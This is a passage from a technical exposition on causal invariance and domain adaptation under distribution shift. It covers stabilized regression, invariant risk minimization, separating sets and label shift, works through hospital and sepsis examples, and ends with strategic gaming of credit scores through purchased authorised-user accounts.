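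4. **Averaging.** The final prediction is the unweighted average of the predictions from all remaining subsets.

The bootstrap cutoff is meant to keep all subsets that predict about as well as the best one, given the amount of data. A feature that appears in only some of these subsets has less influence on the final prediction than one that appears in all of them.

Screening features by their correlation with the outcome can discard the other parent of a stable child. As the blood-thinner example showed, that parent may be uncorrelated with the outcome but still necessary for using the child safely. The lasso is less likely to discard it because it considers all features together.

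Kühne and colleagues adapted the method to classification by replacing the regression, the prediction score and the invariance test with versions for yes-or-no outcomes. They also used it in an experiment with light sensors.

### Tests on simulated graphs

Pfister and colleagues tested stabilized regression on random linear models. Each model had five training environments and ten test environments, which differed in the average values of some variables. They drew the shifts from (−1, 1) in training and from (−10, 10) in testing, so a method had to predict under much larger shifts than those in its training data.

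| | Small graphs | Large graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Variables, including the outcome | 11 | 1,001 |
| Observations per environment | 250 | 100 |
| What shifts | Four randomly chosen features | Each child of the outcome, with probability 0.9 |
| Graphs in which the stable blanket differs from the Markov blanket | 458 | 357 |

In the 542 small graphs where the two blankets were the same, all methods did about equally well except instrumental-variable regression, which was slightly worse. Pfister and colleagues computed it as anchor regression with a very large penalty, γ = 1,000. When the blankets differed, stabilized regression had the lowest errors in the test environments. Least squares, the lasso and anchor regression with a cross-validated γ did not generalise, because the training environments contained only small shifts.

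Instrumental-variable regression also protects against large shifts, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample. Stabilized regression had an even greater advantage over it in the large graphs, where Pfister and colleagues used the lasso to reduce the 1,000 features to ten.

They also ranked the features by their coefficients, which for stabilized regression were averaged over subsets. In the 386 small graphs whose Markov blanket had both stable and unstable features, stabilized regression identified the stable ones best. Least squares and anchor regression were good at finding the Markov blanket but could not separate its stable features from its unstable ones.

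These simulations satisfy the method's assumptions. The relations are linear, there are no hidden common causes, and the variables that shift in testing also shift in training. The training shifts are also easy to detect, because two numbers drawn from (−1, 1) differ by 0.67 on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The results are therefore good evidence that stabilized regression can extrapolate from moderate shifts to large ones, but they don't test how it performs when the training shifts are small.

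### How a weak training shift hides a harmful effect

We can calculate this in the three-variable example, where X₁ is the parent, X₂ is the shifting child and all noise terms have variance 1. Suppose the analyst has 100 patients from each of two hospitals, and the monitor's offset is 0 at one and 0.2 at the other. The analyst tests whether X₁ and X₂ form an invariant set.

The best predictor gives each feature a weight of about one half. Its residual is (N_Y − N₂ − I)/2, which has a standard deviation of 0.71. The average residuals at the two hospitals therefore differ by 0.1. The standard error of this difference is:

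0.71 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.1

The test statistic is thus about 1, and a test at the 5% level rejects only if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This happens about 17% of the time, so the analyst wrongly accepts the set about 83% of the time.

The comparison then selects the set with X₂, because its training error is 0.5, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. At a later hospital where the offset is 10, the error of that set is 25.5 with weights of one half, or about 24.8 if the analyst fits the weights and an intercept to the pooled data. The error with the parent X₁ alone is still 1.

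If the training offsets differ by s and each hospital has n patients, the expected test statistic is s√n/2. Detecting a difference of s = 0.2 with 80% power therefore requires about 785 patients per hospital. In this example, a shift as large relative to the noise as is typical in Pfister and colleagues' small graphs would give a statistic of about 10 with 250 observations per environment. If the training monitors do not differ, the test rejects in only 5% of cases, however many patients there are. Data from one hospital with a clearly different monitor can therefore be more useful than data from thousands of additional patients at similar hospitals.

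Testing at the less strict 10% level would raise the power to 26%, but the test would also reject an invariant set one time in ten. At the 1% level, which Pfister and colleagues used in their simulations, the power would be only 6%.

If a weak test wrongly accepts a set in invariant causal prediction, the intersection of accepted sets can only shrink, so the method may miss causes but won't report more false ones. A search for the best predictor, however, tends to choose wrongly accepted sets because they are often the most predictive. Rojas-Carulla and co-authors' method did this in most runs of the lung-cancer simulation.

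Averaging protects against a wrong test result only if the safe sets predict almost as well as the harmful one. Suppose the stable child X₃ is also available and the test wrongly accepts the set of all three features, whose training error is 0.33. With 200 patients, the bootstrap cutoff in stabilized regression is about 0.41. The stable blanket has an error of 0.50, so stabilized regression excludes it, and every set left in the average contains X₂.

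The stable child also makes the instability harder to detect, because X₂ has a smaller weight when X₃ is available. For the set of all three features, the expected test statistic falls from 1 to 0.8 and the test's power falls from 17% to 13%.

### The mouse study

Pfister and colleagues applied stabilized regression to liver data from mice of 57 inbred strains, with diet (low-fat or high-fat) as the environment. In one analysis, they used protein levels for 3,939 genes in 315 samples, and the outcome was the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol. They wanted to find genes functionally related to Hmgcs1 and to learn whether each relation is the same under both diets.

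They ran the method with and without the stability test. Genes that rank high with the test should have a stable relation to the outcome, and genes that rank much lower with the test than without it should have a relation that changes with the diet. They repeated the analysis on random subsamples and recorded how often each gene was selected. This let them choose a threshold at which the expected number of wrongly selected genes is at most one.

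Many of the genes above the threshold belong to the known cholesterol pathway or to an adjacent one. The data included 16 of the cholesterol pathway's 25 known genes, counting Hmgcs1 itself. Pfister and colleagues also used each gene from seven known pathways in turn as the outcome, and checked how many other genes from the same pathway each method ranked near the top. Stabilized regression did at least as well as the other methods in most cases. Its advantage was clearest for messenger RNA from the ribosome pathway. With protein data, ranking genes by their correlation with the outcome often worked very well.

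This is evidence that the method finds related genes. It doesn't establish that the method correctly sorts them into stable and unstable ones, because the pathway databases list which genes belong together but not whether their relations depend on diet. Pfister and colleagues also draw no conclusion about whether the genes that passed both thresholds are stable. The study also doesn't test how well the predictor works in a new environment, because both diets were part of the training data. Testing that would require mice on a third diet.

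Even the recovery of known genes is an imperfect measure, because a gene that is related to the outcome counts as an error if the database does not list it. The search was also far from exhaustive. After reducing the 3,939 genes to 50, Pfister and colleagues sampled 5,000 of the about 18 million subsets of at most six genes.

### Learned representations

Searching over subsets requires features that are individually meaningful, such as a laboratory value or a protein level, and an image has no such features. In Colored MNIST, colour is an unstable effect of the label, but an analyst can't remove it by deleting pixels, because the same pixels also contain the digit's shape.

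Invariant risk minimization (IRM) avoids this problem by learning a function of all the inputs. It learns a representation Φ of the inputs and a predictor w that uses only the output of Φ. Φ is invariant if the same w is optimal in every training environment. Among such pairs, IRM looks for one that predicts well. Selecting a subset of features is the special case in which Φ discards the others.

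Kühne and colleagues argue for subsets in their own setting and give two examples in which a function satisfies the IRM criterion but fails in a new environment. In their Example 11, all variables are 0 or 1. The environments have numbers e, and the equations are:

- X₁ is 1 with probability e/10.
- Y is 1 with probability 3/4 if X₁ = 1, and 1/4 if X₁ = 0.
- X₂ equals Y, but flipped with probability e/10.

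The training environments are e = 1, 2 and 3, and the test environment is e = 8. Predictions of Y from its cause X₁ are correct 75% of the time in every environment. Predictions from its effect X₂ are correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in the three training environments, but only 20% of the time in the test environment.

Among cases with X₂ = 1, the share with Y = 1 is 79%, 68% and 61% in the three training environments, so the set {X₂} is not invariant. But all three shares are above one half, so the best classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 predicts 1 when X₂ = 1 in every training environment. When X₂ = 0, it always predicts 0. Because the best classifier is the same in all three environments, X₂ satisfies the IRM criterion if the loss is the share of wrong predictions.

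A critic can conclude that the IRM criterion is weaker than invariance and can accept a feature whose relation to the outcome visibly changes. A defender can reply that the fault lies with the loss. With squared loss or log loss, the best prediction is the probability itself, which is different in each environment, so X₂ no longer qualifies, while X₁ still does. Kühne and colleagues make this point themselves. Example 11 is thus a good reason not to use the error rate as the loss in IRM, but it is not an objection to learned representations in general. (Kühne and colleagues also cite two earlier papers on failures of IRM, by Kamath and co-authors and by Rosenfeld and co-authors.)

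Changing the loss does not help in Example 12, the earlier case of two monitors that share an offset I. The function there, a third of the difference between their readings, has an error of 2/3 in training, compared with 1 for the best invariant subset. If the patient's monitor breaks, the function's error rises to 1 + (2 + I²)/9.

This function passes every invariance check that Kühne and colleagues consider. Its error, the distributions of its predictions and residuals, and the outcome's distribution given its prediction all stay the same across the training environments, so no amount of training data could reveal a problem.

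Kühne and colleagues conclude that the function relies on both monitors always shifting together, which is not guaranteed to continue. A subset method does not need this assumption. But the assumption may be correct, for example if the two monitors share a power supply that causes the offset. Discarding both readings then raises the error from 2/3 to 1 for no benefit. Kühne and colleagues accept that functions can be better when the analyst knows what kinds of shifts are possible, and cite anchor regression as an example.

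The disagreement is therefore about how likely the pattern is to break. If the patient's monitor is broken at a share q of future hospitals and the offset is I everywhere, the function has a lower average error than the subset as long as:

q < 3/(5 + I²)

The limit falls from 50% at I = 1 to about 3% at I = 10. An analyst who cares about the worst case should choose the subset if even one hospital might have a broken monitor.

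Subsets also have practical advantages, according to Kühne and colleagues. An auditor can easily verify that a credit-scoring model does not use a prohibited feature, and a hospital has to measure only the selected features.

### Why the search is hard

A set of d features has 2ᵈ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Researchers long suspected that no shortcut exists, and Gu and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If such an algorithm always solved this problem, it could also be used to solve a large class of famous problems in polynomial time, which nobody has managed to do. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

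The theorem is about deciding, from the exact covariances of all variables in two environments, whether any set of features has best linear coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero. Gu and colleagues translate 3SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into this problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "v₁ is true, or v₂ is false, or v₃ is true", and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. They construct two covariance matrices for which every solution of the puzzle corresponds to one invariant set, so a fast test for invariant sets would also solve the puzzle quickly.

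More data can't remove this difficulty, because the question already assumes exact covariances. The problem also remains hard in several cases that one might expect to be easier:

- The best invariant prediction is unique.
- Each feature is correlated with only a few others.
- Every set that is not invariant has clearly different coefficients in the two environments.

Choosing the best small subset in ordinary regression is NP-hard too, but the lasso is fast and usually predicts well even when it selects the wrong features. Gu and colleagues prove that invariant prediction has no comparable general method unless every NP problem can be solved quickly. For any fast algorithm, prediction error will in some cases shrink arbitrarily slowly as the data grow.

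This result concerns the worst case. An analyst with ten features can test all 1,024 subsets on a laptop, and someone who knows the graph can find the stable blanket without any search. But a fast method for many features must rely on additional assumptions or sometimes fail. Anchor regression, for example, is fast because it assumes that the environments only add shifts to a fixed linear system. Gu and colleagues object that such assumptions are often impossible to test. They also mention an earlier method that searches by gradient descent and performs well in practice, but is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

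Their own proposal is a penalty similar to the lasso's. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise:

mean squared error + γ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|

The error is an average over all training environments. The weight wⱼ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when one includes feature j, so unstable features receive a larger penalty. The analyst chooses how much computation to use for these weights. Gu and colleagues prove that a small amount is enough if the relations among the variables have a simple enough structure, which the analyst does not need to know. Without such structure, their method may again need a full search.

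In the three-variable example, suppose the penalty weight is 0 for X₁ and w for X₂, and the training shifts have variance V. The method then gives X₂ the coefficient:

b = (2 − γw)/(2(2 + V))

The coefficient on X₂ is zero once γw reaches 2. But w comes from the training data, so if X₂ has barely shifted there, its penalty is small and γ has to be very large to remove X₂. Anchor regression gives X₂ the coefficient 1/(2 + γV), which approaches zero as γ grows but never reaches it.

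A moderate γ leaves some weight on unstable features, which the analyst may want. Gu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels in photographs. Cows typically stand on grass and camels on sand. In one training environment, 95% of the animals stand on their typical background, and in the other, 70% do. An invariant classifier does not use the background because its relation to the animal varies between environments. This is the safest choice if the share of animals on their typical background could fall to zero, but it gives up useful information wherever that share is above half.

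## What changes when data from the new environment are available?

Once records arrive from the new hospital, the analyst can use them to handle the shift that occurred, rather than preparing for every shift that might occur. Researchers call this task domain adaptation. The new records may be unlabelled, meaning they contain the features but not the outcome, or they may include a few confirmed diagnoses.

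Even unlabelled records can undo a large error. In the example with the parent X₁ and the monitor X₂, the average of the two had an error of 25.5 when the new monitor read 10 too high. The unlabelled readings at that hospital average 10 instead of 0. If the analyst subtracts 10 from every reading, the error falls back to 0.5.

But the readings would also average 10 if the monitor were accurate and a new strain had increased the severity of every patient's illness by 10. In that case, subtracting 10 would raise the error from 25.5 to 100.5. The analyst therefore has to assume something about which mechanisms may have changed in order to use unlabelled data.

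### Separating sets

Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, assume that the outcome's own mechanism is the same in the new environment. They mark that environment with a variable C₁, which is 1 there and 0 in all the training environments. A separating set A blocks every path between C₁ and the outcome, so:

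P(Y | A, C₁ = 0) = P(Y | A, C₁ = 1)

The analyst can estimate the left side from the training data and use it in the new environment.

A separating set has to be invariant for only one new environment, so it can contain effects that a more cautious analyst would leave out. Suppose the new hospital orders blood cultures exactly as the training hospitals did but measures the INR with a different instrument. Immune status and the culture order then form a separating set, while the INR is unsafe. If another hospital has the usual instrument but a stricter ordering protocol, the INR is safe when used together with the blood thinner, but the culture order is unsafe.

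To see what a choice of features costs, let f⁰ be the best predictor in training and f¹ the best predictor in the new environment, with a subscript for the features used. Magliacane and colleagues split the difference between the ideal predictor and the one the analyst uses into two parts:

f¹(all) − f⁰(A) = [f¹(A) − f⁰(A)] + [f¹(all) − f¹(A)]

The term f¹(A) − f⁰(A) is the transfer bias, which arises because the relation between A and the outcome has changed. The term f¹(all) − f¹(A) is the incomplete-information bias, which arises because A leaves out useful features. In the monitor example, the lowest possible error is 0.5, and the mean squares of the two biases add to it:

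| Features | Offset I | Transfer bias, squared | Incomplete-information bias, squared | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Any | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| X₁, X₂ | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25.5 |

Magliacane and colleagues consider only separating sets, which have zero transfer bias, and choose the one with the lowest training error. This is the wrong choice when the shift is small, as the row for I = 1 shows.

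Even with an invariant set, the error depends on how many patients of each kind a hospital has, as we saw with immune status, so their statement that a separating set has the same error in the new environment as in training needs a qualification. The new hospital's unlabelled records contain this information, so the analyst can reweight the training patients to match and estimate the new error before using the predictor.

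### How to certify a set without seeing the outcome

The analyst cannot test directly whether a set separates C₁ from the outcome, because the outcome is missing wherever C₁ = 1. Magliacane and colleagues get around this with further context variables, which describe the setting instead of the patient and already vary within the training data. Let C₂ record whether a hospital has a cancer ward, and suppose the training records show that:

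- sepsis is more common in hospitals with a cancer ward;
- it is equally common in both kinds of hospital among patients with the same immune status;
- both kinds of hospital order cultures equally often for patients with sepsis, and equally often for patients without it.

Conditioning on immune status removes the association between the ward and sepsis, and immune status does not cause the ward, so immune status must be a cause of sepsis. Immune status and sepsis also cannot share a hidden cause. If they did, immune status would be a collider, and conditioning on it would make the ward and sepsis dependent. Similarly, the culture order cannot be a cause of sepsis. If it were, sepsis would be a collider between the ward and the order, and ordering rates would differ between wards among patients with the same sepsis status.

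If C₁ has no arrow into sepsis, every path from C₁ to sepsis goes through immune status or the culture order. Conditioning on immune status blocks the paths through it. The culture order is a collider, so the path through it is blocked as long as we don't condition on the order. Immune status alone is therefore a separating set, even though we have no diagnoses from the new hospital.

A search for invariant sets, such as the one by Rojas-Carulla and co-authors, would instead have chosen immune status and the culture order. This pair predicts better, and it passes every invariance test because the training hospitals all order cultures in the same way. Magliacane and colleagues point out that such a search can fail in this graph, since ordering habits may change for the first time at the new hospital.

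The unlabelled records can show whether the new hospital's ordering practices differ from those of the training hospitals. If the new hospital orders cultures as often as the training hospitals among patients with the same immune status, then under faithfulness C₁ has no arrow into the order, and the analyst can include the order as a predictor.

### Assumptions and results

The method does not need to know the causal graph or which variables the new environment affects, and it allows hidden common causes among the features and the outcome. It assumes that:

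- neither the features nor the outcome cause a context variable, and no hidden cause affects both a context variable and a feature or the outcome;
- the data are faithful to the graph;
- any conditional independence that involves the outcome and holds in the training environments also holds in the new one;
- C₁ has no direct effect on the outcome.

Magliacane and colleagues call the assumption about C₁ strong, but think some such assumption is necessary. They consider it reasonable for experiments that switch off one gene and predict the activity of another, because switching off a gene directly affects only that gene. The assumption is less secure for hospitals. If the new hospital had changed its criteria for sepsis, the three findings from the training hospitals would be the same, so the method would wrongly certify immune status.

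The data can sometimes support this assumption. If the distribution of an effect of sepsis stays the same in the new hospital among patients who are alike in features that sepsis does not influence, then C₁ cannot be a direct cause of sepsis. For example, one could check the INR among patients with the same immune status and use of blood thinners.

In practice, the algorithm ranks all sets of features by their training error and uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether each in turn is separating. The prover may show that the set is separating, show that it is not, or reach neither result. The algorithm uses the first set shown to be separating. If there is none, it makes no prediction, and the analyst has to use another method or accept the risk of a large transfer bias.

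Magliacane and colleagues tested this on 200 random linear models with three variables, two context variables and up to two hidden causes. With 1,000 samples per environment and large shifts, the algorithm gave an answer in 121 cases. In those cases, they compared it with random forests that used the most predictive features regardless of the graph. The advantage of the separating sets grew with the size of the shift, but the random forests were more accurate when the shifts were very small. With only 100 samples per environment, the independence tests were less reliable and accuracy was low.

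They also used blood measurements from 441 normal mice and about ten mice for each of 13 genes that had been switched off. From these they formed 1,000 small prediction tasks, each with three measurements and two of the genes. The algorithm abstained in 170 tasks and did about as well as the random forests in the rest. The test therefore gives no evidence that the algorithm predicts better, though with so few mice per gene it could hardly have detected a moderate advantage.

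### A faster search

The algorithm of Magliacane and colleagues could handle about seven variables on a laptop. Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, prove under similar assumptions that searching inside the outcome's Markov blanket is enough, even with hidden common causes. The number of subsets to test therefore depends on the size of the blanket, not the total number of features.

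Their algorithm, SCTL, first estimates the blanket. If the blanket contains no context variable, SCTL uses all of it. Otherwise, it tests whether the outcome is independent of the context variables given each subset of the blanket, and returns the separating set with the lowest training error. If no subset passes, it returns nothing, like the older method.

This speed can require more data. C₁ is constant in the training data, so an algorithm cannot determine whether C₁ belongs to the blanket if it has outcomes only from that data. Javidian and colleagues suggest using some labelled records from the new environment or, if none are available, a method for learning from missing data.

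In one example, Javidian and colleagues predicted diabetes in patients aged 50 or over from data on younger patients. The mean squared error was 0.29 when they used delayed healing, partial paralysis, blurred vision and weakness, and 0.221 when they used only the first two. They justify using only those two with a graph in which both cause diabetes, but the lower error does not confirm that graph. Doctors usually regard delayed healing as a consequence of diabetes, and if age also raises the risk of diabetes directly, conditioning on symptoms cannot make diabetes independent of age.

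On a cancer dataset with about 400,000 variables and gender as the context variable, SCTL kept 80 of the 100,000 highest-ranked features and was right in 96.25% of cases. AdaBoost, a standard method that ignores causal structure, was right in 96.87%. With a different algorithm for estimating the blanket, SCTL's accuracy was 88.12%.

### When the outcome becomes more or less common

A separating set cannot exist if the new environment acts directly on the outcome, for example through a new strain of a disease. The outcome may still have the same effects as before, so that sick patients have the same symptoms as sick patients elsewhere, and likewise for healthy patients. This situation is called label shift or target shift.

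Consider a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, which is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. What a positive result means depends on how common the disease is:

| Share with the disease | Share with a positive test | Probability of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

A predictor fitted where 10% of people have the disease will give a 50% probability of disease after a positive test, but the correct probability in the new population is 90%.

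The analyst can correct this without any diagnoses. If π is the share of people with the disease, the share q with a positive test is:

q = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

Solving for π gives π = (q − 0.1)/0.8. If half of the new population tests positive, π is 50%. The analyst then multiplies the old predictor's odds by the ratio of the new to the old odds of disease. The old odds of disease are 1 to 9 and the new ones are 1 to 1, so the ratio is 9. After a positive test, the old predictor's odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

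The precision of the correction depends on the quality of the test. With 200 unlabelled patients, the standard error of π is about 4 percentage points. It would be about 35 points if the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, because the share of positive results would hardly change with the share of sick people.

A predictor based on the outcome's parents remains correct if the disease became more common because more people are exposed to its causes. But suppose half of each population is exposed, and the new strain raises the overall risk to 50%. If the risk in the old population was 16% with exposure and 4% without, a predictor based on exposure still outputs those figures. This error can't be detected from unlabelled data on exposure, because the proportion of people exposed has not changed.

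The test results do signal a problem, and the analyst can use them to correct the risk for each group separately. If 58% of exposed people and 42% of the others test positive, the same formula gives risks of 60% and 40%. The analyst has then recovered the outcome's new mechanism from the test result, which is an effect of the outcome, provided that the result depends on exposure only through the disease.

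The correction fails if the test has changed too. Half of the results would also be positive if 10% of people were still sick and the specificity had fallen to about 0.54. With two tests, the analyst can calculate π from each. If the two values differ, at least one test has changed, but the analyst cannot tell which one from the difference alone.

### Why unlabelled effects are more informative than unlabelled causes

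These corrections depend on whether the features are causes or effects of the outcome. If they are effects, their distribution depends on both the outcome's distribution and the mechanism that produces them, so unlabelled data can reveal a change in either. If they are causes, their distribution is separate from the mechanism that produces the outcome. Ha and Chen (2025) conclude in *When few labeled target data suffice* that unlabelled data are uninformative for adaptation when the features are causes but can be useful when they are effects.

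Schölkopf and co-authors distinguished causal from anti-causal learning in 2012. Javidian and colleagues cite their work when linking prediction from causes to covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the outcome given the features does not. Under covariate shift, more unlabelled data can help reweight the training cases, but cannot be used to detect a change in the causal mechanism itself.

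An effect whose mechanism has shifted can even become useful again. Suppose sepsis occurs in 10% of patients with a weak immune system and 1% of the others at every hospital, and that doctors' orders depend only on sepsis. In training, doctors ordered a culture for 90% of patients with sepsis and 5% of those without it. At the new hospital, they order one for 27% of patients with a weak immune system and 20.7% of the others. If a and b are the new ordering rates with and without sepsis:

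- 0.10a + 0.90b = 0.27
- 0.01a + 0.99b = 0.207

The solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, so doctors at the new hospital order cultures for patients without sepsis far more often than doctors did in training. For a patient with a weak immune system and a culture order, the probability of sepsis is 33% at the new hospital, compared with 67% in training. With the new probabilities, the analyst can use the culture order after all.

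This calculation needs a lot of data because the two groups differ by only 9 percentage points in their risk of sepsis, which multiplies sampling error by about 11. With 1,000 patients in each group, the estimated difference between a and b is 0.7, with a standard error of 0.2.

Unlabelled data can also replace anchor regression's guess about the size of future shifts. Suppose the new monitor's offset varies from patient to patient with variance 8. This makes the readings more variable but leaves their covariance with the outcome unchanged. Ha and Chen note that, in such a case, we can calculate the best linear predictor from the features' covariance matrix in the new environment and their covariances with the outcome in training. In our example, this reduces the weight on the monitor from 0.5 to 0.1 and the error from 2.5 to 0.9.

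Some changes can't be detected from the effect X₂ alone. If X₂ := −Y + N₂ at the new hospital, X₂ has the same distribution as before, because Y and the noise are symmetric around zero. With data on the parent X₁, we can detect the reversal because X₁ and X₂ are now negatively correlated, but we have to assume that the outcome still depends on X₁ in the same way. Ha and Chen warn that without labels from the new environment, there is no straightforward way to detect a failed adaptation.

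### A few labelled cases

A handful of labels can settle what unlabelled data leave open. At the hospital where the monitor's readings average 10, the analyst could not tell whether the monitor or the illness had changed. Suppose the true severity of n patients becomes known. The analyst calculates the average error of the half-and-half predictor for these patients and adds it to every later prediction. The expected squared error is then:

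0.5 + 0.5/n

With ten patients it is 0.55, whichever of the two mechanisms changed. When only the monitor changed, two patients are enough to do better than the parent. This few labels are enough because the analyst knows that the shift is a constant and has to estimate only one number.

Ha and Chen develop this idea into a general theory for linear models in which the outcome causes the features. They prove that an analyst who has data only from the new environment needs a number of labels proportional to d, the number of features. In the worst case, this is true even if the analyst also has unlabelled data from that environment. If the analyst also has plenty of training data, the number of labels needed can be proportional to r, the dimension of the shift, which may be far smaller than d.

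They show this for three types of shift:

| What changes | Starting point | Dimension r |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden factors add to the features and the outcome | A predictor that avoids the shifted directions | Number of hidden factors |
| Connections between a few features and the rest | Least squares from the training data | Number of those features |
| How the outcome affects the features | Combinations of features that relate to the outcome in the same way in all training environments | Number of directions in which the training environments differ |

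In each case, the analyst starts with a predictor that needs no labels from the new environment, then uses the few labels available there to correct it in r directions.

One example has three features whose averages shift. The starting predictor has coefficients of 47/272, 59/272 and 71/272, and the best predictor in the new environment has 1/4 for each. The changes in the coefficients are proportional to 7, 3 and −1. The analyst can calculate this direction from unlabelled data, and so needs labels only to determine how far to move along it.

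Ha and Chen also prove that, for hidden factors and changed connections, no other method needs substantially fewer labels. With 1,000 features and r = 5, the number of labels required is on the order of five instead of a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantees require a great deal of training data and, for hidden factors, many unlabelled records from both environments. If the change is in how the outcome affects the features, the training environments must already have varied in the directions in which the new one differs.

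When an analyst doesn't know which type of shift has occurred, Ha and Chen propose fitting a corrected predictor from each of several starting points and using a small labelled validation set to choose among the predictors. The added error from this choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting points.

### How much causal knowledge adds

An analyst with labelled new cases could simply try several predictors on them, so it is also unclear whether causal knowledge is still needed. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for linear regression with many training cases and few labelled new ones. Causal knowledge provides a list of feature sets that may be invariant. The analyst fits predictors to these sets on the training data, then uses the labels to help choose among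 them.

Their example is predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The training and new populations have different skin tones, which changes how one symptom appears. The analyst does not know whether the other symptom changes too. If it does, only the causes are safe predictors. Otherwise, adding that symptom to the causes gives a better set of predictors.

In a linear version, the other symptom is stable and the remaining features shift by t. The errors are the same as in our earlier example with a stable child. When t = 0, using all the features gives an error 0.17 lower than using the stable blanket. The two errors are equal at t = 1.22, and the stable blanket's error is lower by 0.83 at t = 3 and by 10.94 at t = 10.

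Even someone who knows the graph and which variables shift cannot tell whether to use the stable blanket or all the features, because the better choice depends on t. There can also be many more than two candidates. Kostin and colleagues construct a model with d features in which all but one are causes of the outcome and only the remaining feature's mechanism shifts. They prove that more than half of the 2ᵈ feature sets can each be the best choice for some new environment.

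The number of labels needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a number of labels proportional to log(M)/Δ is enough to choose among M candidates. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may require a number proportional to 1/Δ². When Δ = 0.1, 1/Δ is 10 and 1/Δ² is 100.

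Their procedure divides the labelled cases into two halves:

1. It fits a new predictor to one half and discards every candidate that differs from it by more than sampling error could explain. If no candidate is left, it returns the new predictor.
2. On the other half, it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted predictor, discards those that differ too much from the combination, and repeats this until nothing changes.

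The candidate predictors may all perform badly, for instance because the outcome's own mechanism has changed. Comparing them with a predictor fitted only to the new cases protects against this by keeping the final error at most of the same order as that predictor's error.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about 1/Δ labels, any method that picks one of two candidates will, in some cases, pick the worse one with a probability that does not vanish. Methods that combine the candidates cannot avoid an extra error of order Δ either. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when shifts are large, because the unsafe candidates then have such high errors that a few labels are enough to identify them. When the margin is small, the labels are too few to identify the better candidate, but choosing the wrong one of two adds little error.

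In simulations of the skin-cancer example with four labelled cases, the procedure kept all the features when the shift was small and switched to the stable blanket when it was large. At medium shifts it did worse than the stable blanket. A longer list of candidates widened this gap, so causal knowledge helped by shortening the list. With eight labelled cases, the gap was much smaller.

The guarantee requires more labels than this, at least about d log d, so it does not cover a hospital with 1,000 features and 50 diagnoses. The advantage over fitting a new predictor is that the number of labels required does not grow as the analyst demands a smaller error, as long as the margins are large enough.

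Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with a known causal graph. They trained on three environments with 10,000 samples each and tested on one with a strong shift. The predictor that used all features without adaptation had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then the predictor that used only the features invariant causal prediction identified as causes. Their procedure had a low error with few labels and was better than simple selection when more labels were available.

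Another test used 21 candidate predictors, built on features from a pretrained neural network, to predict brightness from images of the tunnel. Invariant risk minimization had about the same high error as ordinary fitting because the training environments were too similar for it to help. With labelled images from the new environment, the procedure did about as well as the best candidate or a newly fitted predictor, whichever was better, while simple selection was sometimes worse than fitting a new predictor. The results are averages over only five runs, and the procedure's two constants were set by a rule of thumb that the theorem does not cover.

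## What happens when people can change the effects that a predictor uses?

The shifts so far did not depend on the predictor. But people who know which features a predictor uses may change those features to get a better result. If the analyst then retrains on the changed data and publishes a new predictor, people may respond to that one too.

Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses a car's colour and number of safety features to predict whether the driver will file a claim. Installing safety features lowers both the premium and the real risk, while choosing a different colour may lower only the premium.

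They model such situations as a game between a leader, who publishes the predictor, and a follower, who responds to it:

1. The leader uses training data to choose a predictor f.
2. The follower sees f, or can query it, and chooses the environment e with the highest utility Vₑ(f).
3. The leader's loss is the risk Rₑ(f) in that environment.

If E\*(f) is the set of the follower's best choices, the leader wants the predictor that minimises:

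sup Rₑ(f) over all e in E\*(f)

The follower can change any feature that has an arrow from E, but not the outcome's mechanism. One follower can represent a whole population under certain conditions on what each person observes. Kühne and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, many individuals choosing for themselves have the same overall effect as one follower who sets a rule for everyone.

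### Buying a credit history

In the United States, a credit-card holder can name an authorised user, who may use the card but is not liable for the bill. The account's whole history then appears on the user's credit record, including the years before the user joined. Regulation B, a federal rule, requires lenders to consider such an account when the card holder is the applicant's spouse. Credit records do not show which authorised users are spouses, so scoring models traditionally treated all authorised-user accounts like the applicant's own.

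In 2007, companies began to sell this status. An applicant pays $1,000 to $2,000 to join a stranger's old, well-maintained account, but never receives a card. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit class. The estimate comes from *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Brevoort, Avery and Canner, 2013), and a working paper of the same title (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains the calculation.

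In the working paper, Avery and colleagues simulated the purchase rather than following actual customers. They added one account to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003 and recomputed the scores with a model built at the Federal Reserve. The added account had a perfect payment history, and its age and credit limit were at the 90th percentile, so the figures are close to an upper bound on what an applicant can gain.

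| Borrowers | Subprime who move up | Near-prime who move up |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 34.9% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 50.4% | 73.8% |
| Two or more delinquencies in the past 24 months | 7.9% | 3.4% |

The simulation changes only the credit record, so it assumes that the purchase does not affect repayment. This is plausible because the applicant cannot use the account. Nobody knows how many people buy such accounts, because they are hard to identify from credit records.

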